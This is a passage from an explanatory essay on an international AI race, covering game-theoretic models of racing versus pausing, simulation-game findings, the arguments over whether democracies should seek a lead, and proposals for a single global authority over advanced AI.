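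*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong forum post that applies Fearon's theory to AI, estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage. This is one writer's judgement, but the argument holds even if the chance is lower, as long as it is substantial. Once a country had such an advantage, nobody could make it keep its earlier promises, so its rivals might prefer to attack before it gained one. They might accept its superintelligence if it could guarantee that it would share the benefits and leave them alone. Good government at home is a weak guarantee of this, because foreigners cannot vote there.

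Fearon also described commitment problems over bargains that change the parties' future bargaining power, and Powell (2006) argues that these share a basic mechanism with the other kinds. A pause in AI research would be such a bargain, because a state that gave up research would also have less bargaining power in the next negotiation. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that in Fearon's and Powell's models a rising state never starts the war, because peace lets its power grow. In these models, the danger in an AI race would come from the state that was falling behind. However, the models are incomplete, since Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War.

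### How much trust would be enough

A simple game shows when good institutions could prevent a race. Two states each choose either to cooperate by holding back or to race. The numbers are invented, and each shows what one state receives.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State cooperates** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 8 | 4 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival cooperates. On average, cooperating is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 4*p*. Cooperating is the better choice if 10*p* is more than 4 + 4*p*, which is true when *p* is more than two thirds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each side prefers to cooperate if the other will and to race if it won't, so mutual cooperation and a mutual race are both stable.

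If the value of racing alone rises from 8 to 12, racing is worth 4 + 8*p*, and cooperating is better only if *p* is greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to a mutual race.

In the stag hunt, if courts, legislatures and open politics raised a rival's confidence in a state's restraint from 60% to 70%, they would turn a race into an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, even 100% confidence would not help, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still gain 2 by cheating. Whether trustworthy government can help therefore depends on how much a state would gain by racing alone.

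### The case that racing always pays

Pessimists think the gain is enormous. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post that disagrees with them, quotes two. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that being months behind could mean being left behind permanently, and that any arms control agreement would be very unstable in a tight race. Hunter Ash, a commentator, argues that nuclear deterrence is not a model for AI. A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them unused as a threat, but if a superintelligent system is as dangerous as its critics believe, building it is the same as using it. He says a country that had honoured a pause would have nothing to retaliate with.

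Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a condition for when the pessimists are right. Their report, for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in nearly all economic and military tasks. Each chooses a baseline pace or a faster one that neglects safety. The first to succeed receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A country at the baseline pace has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating an accelerating rival. If either country accelerates, both suffer a cost *c* from accidents, misuse or conflict. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if:

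*(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c*

For example, suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a careful country has a 25% chance of beating a hasty one. Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, which is worth a quarter of the 80-point difference, or 20. If the shared harm from accelerating is 15, both countries accelerate. If it is 30, the game becomes a stag hunt, and both can hold back as long as each expects the other to.

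Abraham and colleagues don't estimate any of these quantities, so the title of their report is more pessimistic than its result. They expect acceleration to continue until states can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the danger. Two of their assumptions make restraint look less attractive than it may be. They assume that one country is certain to build AGI, so nobody can prevent it by holding back. They also assume that the full harm falls on everyone as soon as one country accelerates, so a careful country facing a hasty rival prevents no harm. If two hasty countries were more dangerous than one, holding back alone would reduce the danger. The report lists this among the changes that could alter its conclusions, along with differences in what the two countries believe.

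*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan 2025), a preliminary working paper by a consultant, is more broadly pessimistic. It argues that coordination fails when five conditions all hold: there are many independent actors, each actor's choice harms the others, racing is each actor's best choice whatever the others do, everyone would be better off if all held back, and nobody can easily enforce restraint. Dasdan believes AI development meets all five. In his account, a developer that accelerates gains a decisive lead if its rivals hold back, and a developer that holds back becomes obsolete if its rivals accelerate.

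Dasdan also argues that the winner of a race would probably deploy an unsafe system, so even winning would have a negative expected value. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that racing is always the better choice, because a developer that expected ruin from racing alone would do better to join a general pause. He could answer that a developer whose rivals had all stopped would have time to be careful, but then his claim depends on how much safer a lone racer would be. He concedes that the people in charge may not take catastrophic risks into account at all. If they don't, he thinks they would still race and would still all end up worse off because of the wasted money and talent.

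Dasdan's evidence about institutions is mixed. OpenAI began as a non-profit and later changed its legal form twice to raise more money, which supports his claim that competition can overwhelm an institution designed to resist it. He also cites Russia and Ukraine, which went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite earlier international talks on weapons. This example is weaker because the two countries were already at war and drones don't threaten to destroy the side that uses them. Dasdan also compares AI with working hours, which he says competition has kept long even in European democracies with strong institutions. Yet he cites research that attributes most of the difference between European and American hours to European labour regulation, so institutions seem to have made a considerable difference. He says that one event that would prove him wrong is a voluntary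 pause that major developers verifiably kept for at least 12 months.

### The case that fear makes restraint pay

Optimists reply that a developer could lose control of what it builds, and would then suffer along with everyone else. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) writes that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly."

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* turns this into a calculation. It assigns a value of 1 to winning with a system that stays under control, −1 to losing to such a system, and 0 to a mutual pause. If the winner loses control, both sides lose *D*. If only one side races, its expected payoff is (1 − *q*) − *qD*, where *q* is the chance of losing control. A mutual pause is stable when this payoff is negative, which means *q* is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + *D*). If losing control is as bad as winning is good, the risk must exceed 50%, as Ash says. The threshold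 falls to 10% if losing control is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

A stable pause still requires trust, because racing remains the best response to a rival that races. The post's payoffs also imply how much trust is needed. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state must be about 63% sure that its rival will pause when the risk of catastrophe is 15%, and about 44% sure when it is 20%. When the risk is only slightly above 10%, the state must be almost certain. Trustworthy institutions would therefore matter most at intermediate risks, which are high enough to make a pause possible but too low to make it easy.

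These results depend on how leaders compare the catastrophe with the prize. One reader of the post objected that winning might be worth as much as catastrophe would cost, if the winner's values came to govern resources far beyond Earth, and suggested that a leader might see superintelligence as the only chance of escaping death from old age. The author answered that few officials think this way, though company heads might. The author also notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both run companies that are racing, have each put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. Their racing doesn't show which game they are in, because leaders who distrust their rivals also race in a stag hunt.

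Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach an even more hopeful result. In their model a state that pauses halts temporarily to make its system as safe as possible, and one side still wins in the end. A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe costs *C*. For two equally capable states, when the technology is fairly predictable, their formulas imply:

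| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to |
| Above about 8.9 | Each pauses even if the other races |

No trust is needed above 8.9, whereas in the other two models it is needed at every realistic level of risk. The difference arises because a state that pauses still has about an 18% chance of beating a rival that races, and if it wins, the world avoids the danger. In RAND's model, the harm occurs even if the careful state wins.

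Agreement is easier when there is less to gain from winning. If the loser could still expect 30% of the value of winning, the first threshold would fall from 1.6 to about 0.8, so a credible promise to share the benefits could encourage agreement as much as a frightening accident would. A large lead makes agreement harder because racing is the weaker state's best chance of catching up. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both paused, the weaker state would join a pause only if it rated the harm from catastrophe above about 3.6, while the leader would agree at a much lower level.

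The 15% figure comes from surveys in which AI researchers guessed at the chance of disaster, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that such surveys are very uncertain. If the risk were 5%, the first threshold would rise to about 2.9. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries and new national safety institutes. Much of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including the American presidential order that lapsed with the next president. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

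RAND's model and the optimists' models both produce a stag hunt if the shared danger is large enough and a race if it is small enough. The two camps disagree about how likely a hurried developer is to lose control and how bad that would be compared with the value of winning. No one has measured either, and none of these models' results depend on whether a government is accountable.

### What people did in simulated races

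Some evidence comes from a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game, held between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasting almost 200 hours in total.

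Much of what happened in the games fits the view that the race drives behaviour. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally. Players usually formed national blocs, and theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. A losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system, much as Fearon's theory would predict. Cooperation usually came only after governments took charge of their companies, through nationalisation in China or public-private partnerships in the United States, and even then deception was common. Yet the games that ended well almost always involved coordination between rivals.

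Government type did matter in these games, but the results would disappoint supporters of accountable government. Elections disrupted long-term American strategy, while the Chinese teams were generally more consistent and rational about reducing risk. The facilitators came to think a good outcome depended on an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states. Such a guarantee would address the fear of being at a winner's mercy, but it would face the same commitment problem as any other promise.

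The games are weak evidence about how real governments would behave. The findings rest on three facilitators' recollections, collected by an independent interviewer, and the game's designers built a race into the rules. The designers also wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, which may have influenced what players did and what facilitators noticed. Players faced no real risk of losing an election or a war. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. The contrast between the two countries may therefore reflect what players believed about American and Chinese politics.

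### The institutionalists' reply

Supporters of accountable government can accept this game theory and still object to where the numbers come from. The models treat each state as one person with fixed preferences, so they cannot show that domestic institutions are unimportant. Fearon notes that such a model leaves out audience costs, because they require a leader who answers to someone else. Roussel and colleagues list the same gap among their limitations and point out that an American governing party is also playing a game to keep power, on a four-year cycle. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model competing firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* and find that the danger depends partly on institutions that affect how developers balance speed against safety.

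Institutions can change the payoffs by punishing cheating. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, racing alone was worth 12. If a leader who secretly broke a pause had an 80% chance of being exposed, and exposure lowered the payoff by 5 through lost office or criminal penalties, the expected penalty would be 4. Racing alone would then be worth 8, and the game would again be a stag hunt, where trust is useful, but only because the penalty had reduced the temptation to cheat.

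Accountability may also affect how leaders weigh the prize against the danger. A ruler who expects to keep much of the prize has more reason to risk a catastrophe than the citizens who would share in it. Suppose that losing control would be nine times as bad for the citizens as winning would be good, but only three times as bad for the ruler. By the optimists' formula, the citizens would want a mutual pause at any risk above 10%, while the ruler would want one only above 25%. Voters who could remove the ruler might narrow that gap, unless they too cared mainly about winning.

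Leaders act on the danger they perceive, so their beliefs matter as much as the payoffs. A free press and an independent legislature can bring a scientist's warning to a leader whose advisers would rather not mention it, but they can just as easily spread the claim that the country is about to lose the race. RAND's model assumes that both governments judge the danger the same way, so it cannot show what happens when only one of them hears the warning.

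The reply's most serious difficulty is that a leader with a decisive advantage might escape punishment by voters and courts as easily as by foreign rivals. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests building the constraint into the technology, with AI systems that would refuse to help their own country disempower others. Rivals would then need a way to confirm that the systems really would refuse and that nobody could remove the constraint later.

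## The view that democracies should get a lead first

Other people think that if there is going to be a race, it matters a great deal who wins. They want democracies to build the most capable AI first, use their lead to make it safe, and then offer their rivals an agreement. They would wait because they doubt that anyone can get a good agreement from rivals who still think they might win.

### The case for a lead

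The best-known statement of this view is *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. One of his main examples is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition that barely matched it in numbers destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He argues that a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive if superintelligent systems did decades of weapons research in a few years. He thinks the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

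A dictator with that much power could be impossible to remove. Robotic soldiers and police would not join a coup or a popular revolt, and AI systems could check every citizen for signs of disloyalty. Aschenbrenner says he favors democracy because he doesn't know which values are right and wants a system that can still correct its mistakes.

A lead would also give democracies time for safety work. Aschenbrenner thinks a developer might need to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion. A country with a two-year lead could do this and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so it would probably not pause.

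He considers a safety treaty between equal rivals "fanciful". He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so a country that cheated by building more would have gained little. An agreement not to build superintelligence would be more like complete nuclear disarmament, because the first country to cheat could overpower the others. He would therefore seek a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

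Aschenbrenner also expected the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. He was especially worried about theft. He thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their most important ideas, or even a finished model.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further in 2024 and recommended that the government start a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the recommendation and criticises it.

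Dario Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to hold the lead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Coalition members would share chips and chip-making equipment but deny them to adversaries. They would also defend one another, coordinate their safety rules and share benefits such as new medicines. Members would remain sovereign but would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. The coalition would start with democracies and then admit any country that met its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world would eventually join.

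Aschenbrenner has since founded an investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to a course page from Aalborg University. The commission's goal of winning the race has become presidential policy. In September 2026 President Trump rejected calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. Amodei has become more cautious. In June he wrote of containing and outcompeting repressive governments that stayed outside the coalition. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he also called for democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, though without giving up the American lead.

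### Five premises

For the strategy to work as its supporters intend, five things have to be true:

1. Democracies are ahead, and their lead would give them a decisive advantage.
2. They can keep the lead for long enough to use it.
3. They will spend part of it on safety.
4. The government or company that wins will remain accountable.
5. The losing side will not attack before the race is over.

If the five premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. That would not be enough reason to reject the strategy, because the alternatives also depend on uncertain premises.

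But these premises are not independent. A larger advantage would give the losing side more reason to attack and make the winner harder to hold to account. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, makes a similar argument. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, a race would increase the risks of war between great powers, losing control of AI, and undermining liberal democracy. They conclude that the two countries face a problem of trust, like the stag hunt.

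### How much the lead is worth

In *The Race to What?*, the commentator Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. He argues that a slightly better model does not by itself bring military domination, because war also depends on factories, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics. Aschenbrenner himself notes, for example, that China built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He would answer that superintelligent systems could build robot factories, but building them would take time, and a rival could respond in the meantime.

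In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also doubt that the winner would necessarily gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent attacker. If he is right, the United States would be in less danger from coming second than Aschenbrenner fears. It would also gain less from a lead, because China could still deter an attack and would have less reason to accept American terms.

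### Whether the lead would last

Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could catch up by building more computing power and stealing American research. Chinese factories could already make good enough chips, at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance. He expected American research ideas to be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But a thief would need only the main ideas, which he thought someone could explain in an hour-long call. If the two countries had equal clusters and American ideas were worth a factor of ten, a successful theft would eliminate that tenfold lead.

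Amodei wants to protect the lead with tighter export controls on chips and the machines that make them, and with stronger measures against model theft, according to The Indian Express in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The United States has not applied export controls consistently. Rendall and colleagues note that it has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They also expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. If they are right, chip controls could delay a rival but not stop it permanently.

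They also warn that the United States might start a race and lose it. They think China does not yet seem to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see none of the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and Chinese officials do not talk publicly as if they were in such a race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

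This evidence is useful but limited, because a secret programme would leave few public signs. It also contradicts Aschenbrenner less than it seems to, because he predicted that China would start an all-out effort later, once automated programming and huge investments made AGI look close. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could push China into one. Both could be right, and if China started racing, it would be hard to tell which cause had mattered more.

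Some people who warn about China have a financial interest in the subject. Lawfare observed in 2024 that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis. The Decoder reports in *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* that critics have accused Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. None of this proves the warnings are false, but it is a good reason to look for evidence from people without a financial interest.

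### Whether the time would go to safety

A lead makes it possible to slow down, but leaders still have to decide to do so. If they cannot see inside a rival's laboratories, they may not know how far ahead they are, and may be too afraid of a secret Chinese project to slow down. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would divert money and researchers from safety work, and that secrecy would make public debate about the risks harder. They also quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid falling behind.

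Aschenbrenner assumed that the American government would care about safety once it was ahead. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. Another administration might behave differently, but the strategy would still depend on who was president at the critical moment.

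Amodei's June proposals would leave less to the president's discretion. Independent evaluators would have to test the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block the release of a dangerous model. Blocking releases would do less to address recursive self-improvement, because a company can use a model to build its successor without releasing it. Amodei has since proposed placing evaluators inside companies to check how they train their models, which would address this problem more directly.

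Aschenbrenner's two uses for a lead also conflict. He wants the United States to spend some of it on safety, but also to be so far ahead that China must negotiate. Every month of pausing would reduce the pressure on China unless China paused as well. Suppose China would accept American terms only if it were at least 20 months behind. With a 24-month lead, the United States could then spend at most four months on safety before making its offer, not the six he mentions. It could pause for longer after China signed, but only if it could check that China was complying.

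### Whether the winner would stay accountable

Aschenbrenner trusts American institutions to preserve freedom and a variety of values. Yet the robotic army and mass surveillance that he fears in China would be just as useful to an American president who wanted to stay in power. Katzke and Futerman list damage to liberal democracy as one of three main risks, and Rendall and colleagues make the same objection to an American monopoly. A project modelled on the Manhattan Project would make the problem worse if it kept its work secret from the courts, journalists and most of Congress.

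Amodei accepts that the danger exists in democracies. In a January 2026 essay, he argued that they should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", The Decoder reports. In June he proposed specific safeguards. Autonomous weapons would have to obey court orders and legislation, and a court or legal review panel might be able to switch them off. The government could not use fully autonomous weapons against its own people, or buy their personal data in bulk for surveillance. Anyone facing government action would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Amodei also wants checks on companies, because he thinks it would be unsafe to entrust such powerful AI entirely to them.

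These safeguards would answer much of the objection if they were in place before anyone gained a decisive advantage. But Amodei himself complains that Congress can take several years to act and that AI can change enormously in that time. The strategy might therefore require a country to advance its AI research faster than it can pass the laws that would make winning safe.

Even an accountable American government would answer mainly to Americans. Amodei's coalition would give other democracies access to chips and a part in setting common rules. This is more protection than an American monopoly would offer them, but it would not necessarily give them control over the most capable systems. If those systems were all in American companies' data centres, an ally that disagreed with Washington could leave the coalition but could not stop the United States from using the systems.

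### Whether the losing side would wait

Aschenbrenner admits that his strategy would be dangerous for a time. He writes that "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", because each country would want to disable its rival's computing clusters before the rival gained a permanent advantage. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, so a war could start there.

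Rendall and colleagues are not convinced that a losing country would attack. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not work, and bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres would be extremely risky. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that leaders might take a similar risk if they saw that a rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

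They think a race could also cause a war that nobody planned. A country that was falling behind might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, so that it could respond faster. Rivals can count missiles and aircraft, but AI capabilities are much harder to measure, so both sides might go into a crisis expecting to win. One of them might not know that hackers had already disabled part of its defences.

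Aschenbrenner's offer to China is partly an attempt to prevent a last-minute attack, but it has the same commitment problem as the bargains in Fearon's theory. A simple example shows how much trust the offer would require. Suppose Chinese leaders value full independence at 100, a kept American promise at 40, and a broken one at 0. Trying to sabotage the American project subtracts 20 from their payoff. If the sabotage works, they keep full independence, and if it fails, they get nothing.

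| Chance that sabotage works | Value of sabotage | Trust in the American promise needed to accept the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | More than 25% |
| 50% | 30 | More than 75% |
| 60% | 40 | No amount is enough |

The numbers are invented, but they show that an offer made from a strong position could still fail if sabotage were fairly easy. Amodei's other proposals could also reduce China's trust. The Decoder reports that he favours using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which is the opposite of the noninterference that Aschenbrenner would promise. Chinese state media have also been hostile to Amodei's plan for pacing. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a September 2026 commentary, the Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

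### The danger of holding back alone

Supporters of a lead can accept many of these objections and still ask what the United States should do instead. If it stopped alone, other developers would decide how much risk everyone faced. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone else. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Amodei writes that not building AI could leave authoritarian powers in control of it. Even Bauschard, who finds Amodei's warnings about China poorly supported, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

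This is a strong argument against stopping unilaterally, but few of the critics recommend that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer international cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence. They argue that fear of a rival's decisive advantage is as good a reason to cooperate, because an agreement could prevent either side from gaining one.

Rendall and colleagues are less confident about agreements to restrict AI, because these would face some of the same obstacles as past plans for international control of atomic energy. They have more hope for shared safety research. No country wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligent system, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent it. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety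 research would reduce the danger of an accident, but it would not address Aschenbrenner's other fear, because a dictator whose AI reliably obeyed him would be more dangerous to other countries than one who kept losing control of it, at least until an accident harmed everyone.

Some researchers want to extend the American lead while preparing for an agreement. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage risks and more influence in negotiations. It also recommends diplomacy and faster work on ways to verify agreements between countries that distrust each other. This plan does not require a decisive victory, so it avoids some of the problems with Aschenbrenner's strategy. But China might not be able to tell whether the United States wants a modest lead for bargaining or wants to dominate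 it, since in either case the United States would restrict chip exports and try to stay ahead. A Chinese official who distrusted Washington could also use the argument that a country shouldn't hold back alone to justify a Chinese lead.

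## The case for a single controlling authority

Supporters of a single controlling authority want to remove the rivalry in AI development rather than have one side win it, because a race continues as long as the side that is behind has a chance of catching up. They want one body to control the most capable AI. That body could then decide how fast research proceeds without fear of being overtaken.

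### What a singleton is

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and controls major matters such as taxation and the division of territory.

The definition leaves open who is in charge and how well they govern. A singleton could be an elected world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. Even a moral code could qualify, if it told its followers to favour one another and enough of them could detect and punish people who didn't follow it. A singleton might also enforce only a few rules and leave everything else to people with different aims, as a liberal democracy does. So someone can want a single authority over advanced AI without wanting a world government that runs everything.

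All singletons could solve coordination problems that affect the whole world, such as arms races. Bostrom thinks humanity will more likely than not form one eventually, because people have organised themselves in ever larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies. This trend is weak evidence that a singleton will form, since every earlier stage left several independent powers.

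He also describes the main danger, which is that a bad singleton might last forever if its surveillance were good enough. When a country adopts a ruinous policy, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to places that do better. A singleton would have no neighbours. A good one could reduce the risk by deliberately preserving different societies inside itself, but a bad one would have little reason to.

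### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the most developed case for accepting that danger. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if anybody could have made them from glass, metal and a battery, but they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few states can produce.

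Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate on vital security matters, and people and governments have a wide range of motives. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that global output falls by more than half for over a decade.

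Home-made nuclear bombs would be dangerous because of a few murderous individuals. An AI race is closer to another of his cases, in which powerful states have an incentive to do something catastrophic. His example is the physicist Edward Teller's worry in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations ruled this out. But suppose they had shown a 1% chance, and that settling the question would have taken ten more years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would not wait. A developer that doubted it could control its next model and feared a rival would face the same choice.

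The argument for a single authority over AI then runs as follows:

1. Some technology, possibly self-improving AI, will probably devastate a world of independent rivals.
2. Those rivals will not reliably give the technology up or become peaceful enough to handle it safely.
3. Policing inside each country cannot solve the problem, because the governments themselves have the incentive to take the risk.
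4. Only a body able to make every major state comply can prevent the disaster.
5. Such a body takes years to build, so people have to start before the danger is obvious to everyone.

Step 1 needs the most evidence. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. For AI, supporters would have to show that recursive self-improvement is likely to end in catastrophe when rivals pursue it, and the available estimates of that likelihood are mostly guesses.

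A very high risk could also weaken step 2. In the models of the race described earlier, rivals hold back even without an authority if they believe that racing will probably ruin them. A single authority would be most useful when the danger is serious but leaders underrate it, or when the prize still tempts them. Bostrom responds that both superpowers in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. The same history can support the other side, because the world survived those decades without a world authority, though scholars disagree about how much of that was luck.

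Even if all five steps are correct, they justify only a narrow power to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation, and they don't require that power to be fair. Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower imposing a solution in an emergency would be enough for his argument. He says almost nothing in the paper about the drawbacks of global governance, and asks readers to weigh them separately.

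The case for a single authority depends heavily on how dangerous rivalry is. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose that rivalry carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, or about 40% over 50 years. An authority that removed this danger but had a 20% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny would be safer, if the two outcomes were equally bad. If rivalry carried a risk of only 0.1% a year, or about 5% over 50 years, the authority would be the greater danger.

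### What one authority would gain

The strongest reason to want one authority over self-improving AI is that it could pause without falling behind. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, argues that being able to pause for even a few months at a time during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable.

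But the power to stop is useful only if the authority uses it. The note proposes training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that the project gets decisively ahead. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in return for more control over development. That exchange is worthwhile only if the people in charge slow down at the dangerous points.

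One project might also be easier to secure than several competing companies, because thieves would have fewer places from which to steal a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. But an international project would give people from more countries access to the weights, and a successful thief would get the best system in the world.

An authority could also share the gains more widely. Bostrom argues that a singleton set up in advance could distribute benefits more fairly than one created by whoever won a decisive advantage. The promise of shared gains could help establish the authority, since states have less reason to race if the loser still gets a substantial share.

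### Four designs

Most proposals for a joint project model it on an existing institution. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) compares several proposals and adds its own, in which people and governments around the world buy shares in AI companies. Other proposals would ban the most dangerous research.

| Design | Who decides | Who pays | Who may leave | Who can stop the project |
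|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory, like CERN | Member governments together | Member governments | Depends on the treaty, but departing scientists would keep what they had learned | Member governments together |
| Consortium, like Intelsat | Members, with votes weighted by investment | Member governments and private investors | The draft treaty does not say | Founding members, through switches in the data centres |
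| Open global investment | Shareholders and a board, under the host country's laws | Shareholders | Any investor, by selling shares | The host government, and perhaps a group of foreign governments |
| Treaty ban | The states that sign | Each state pays for enforcement, and everyone forgoes some benefits | A state that left could start racing again | Each state stops its own developers, and the others act if it does not |

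#### A joint laboratory

Many governments paid for CERN, the European physics laboratory, to build the Large Hadron Collider. Bostrom grants that a similar laboratory for AGI could be fairer than an American project and more acceptable to other great powers, but he doubts that it could keep secrets. It would employ people from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, and any of them might steal a model before it was safe to release. Fundamental physics does not have this problem. He also expects such a laboratory to be slow to set up and to need massive public funding. Bostrom may be too pessimistic because he is arguing for a rival design, but a supporter of the CERN model would still have to answer his point about secrecy.

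#### A consortium

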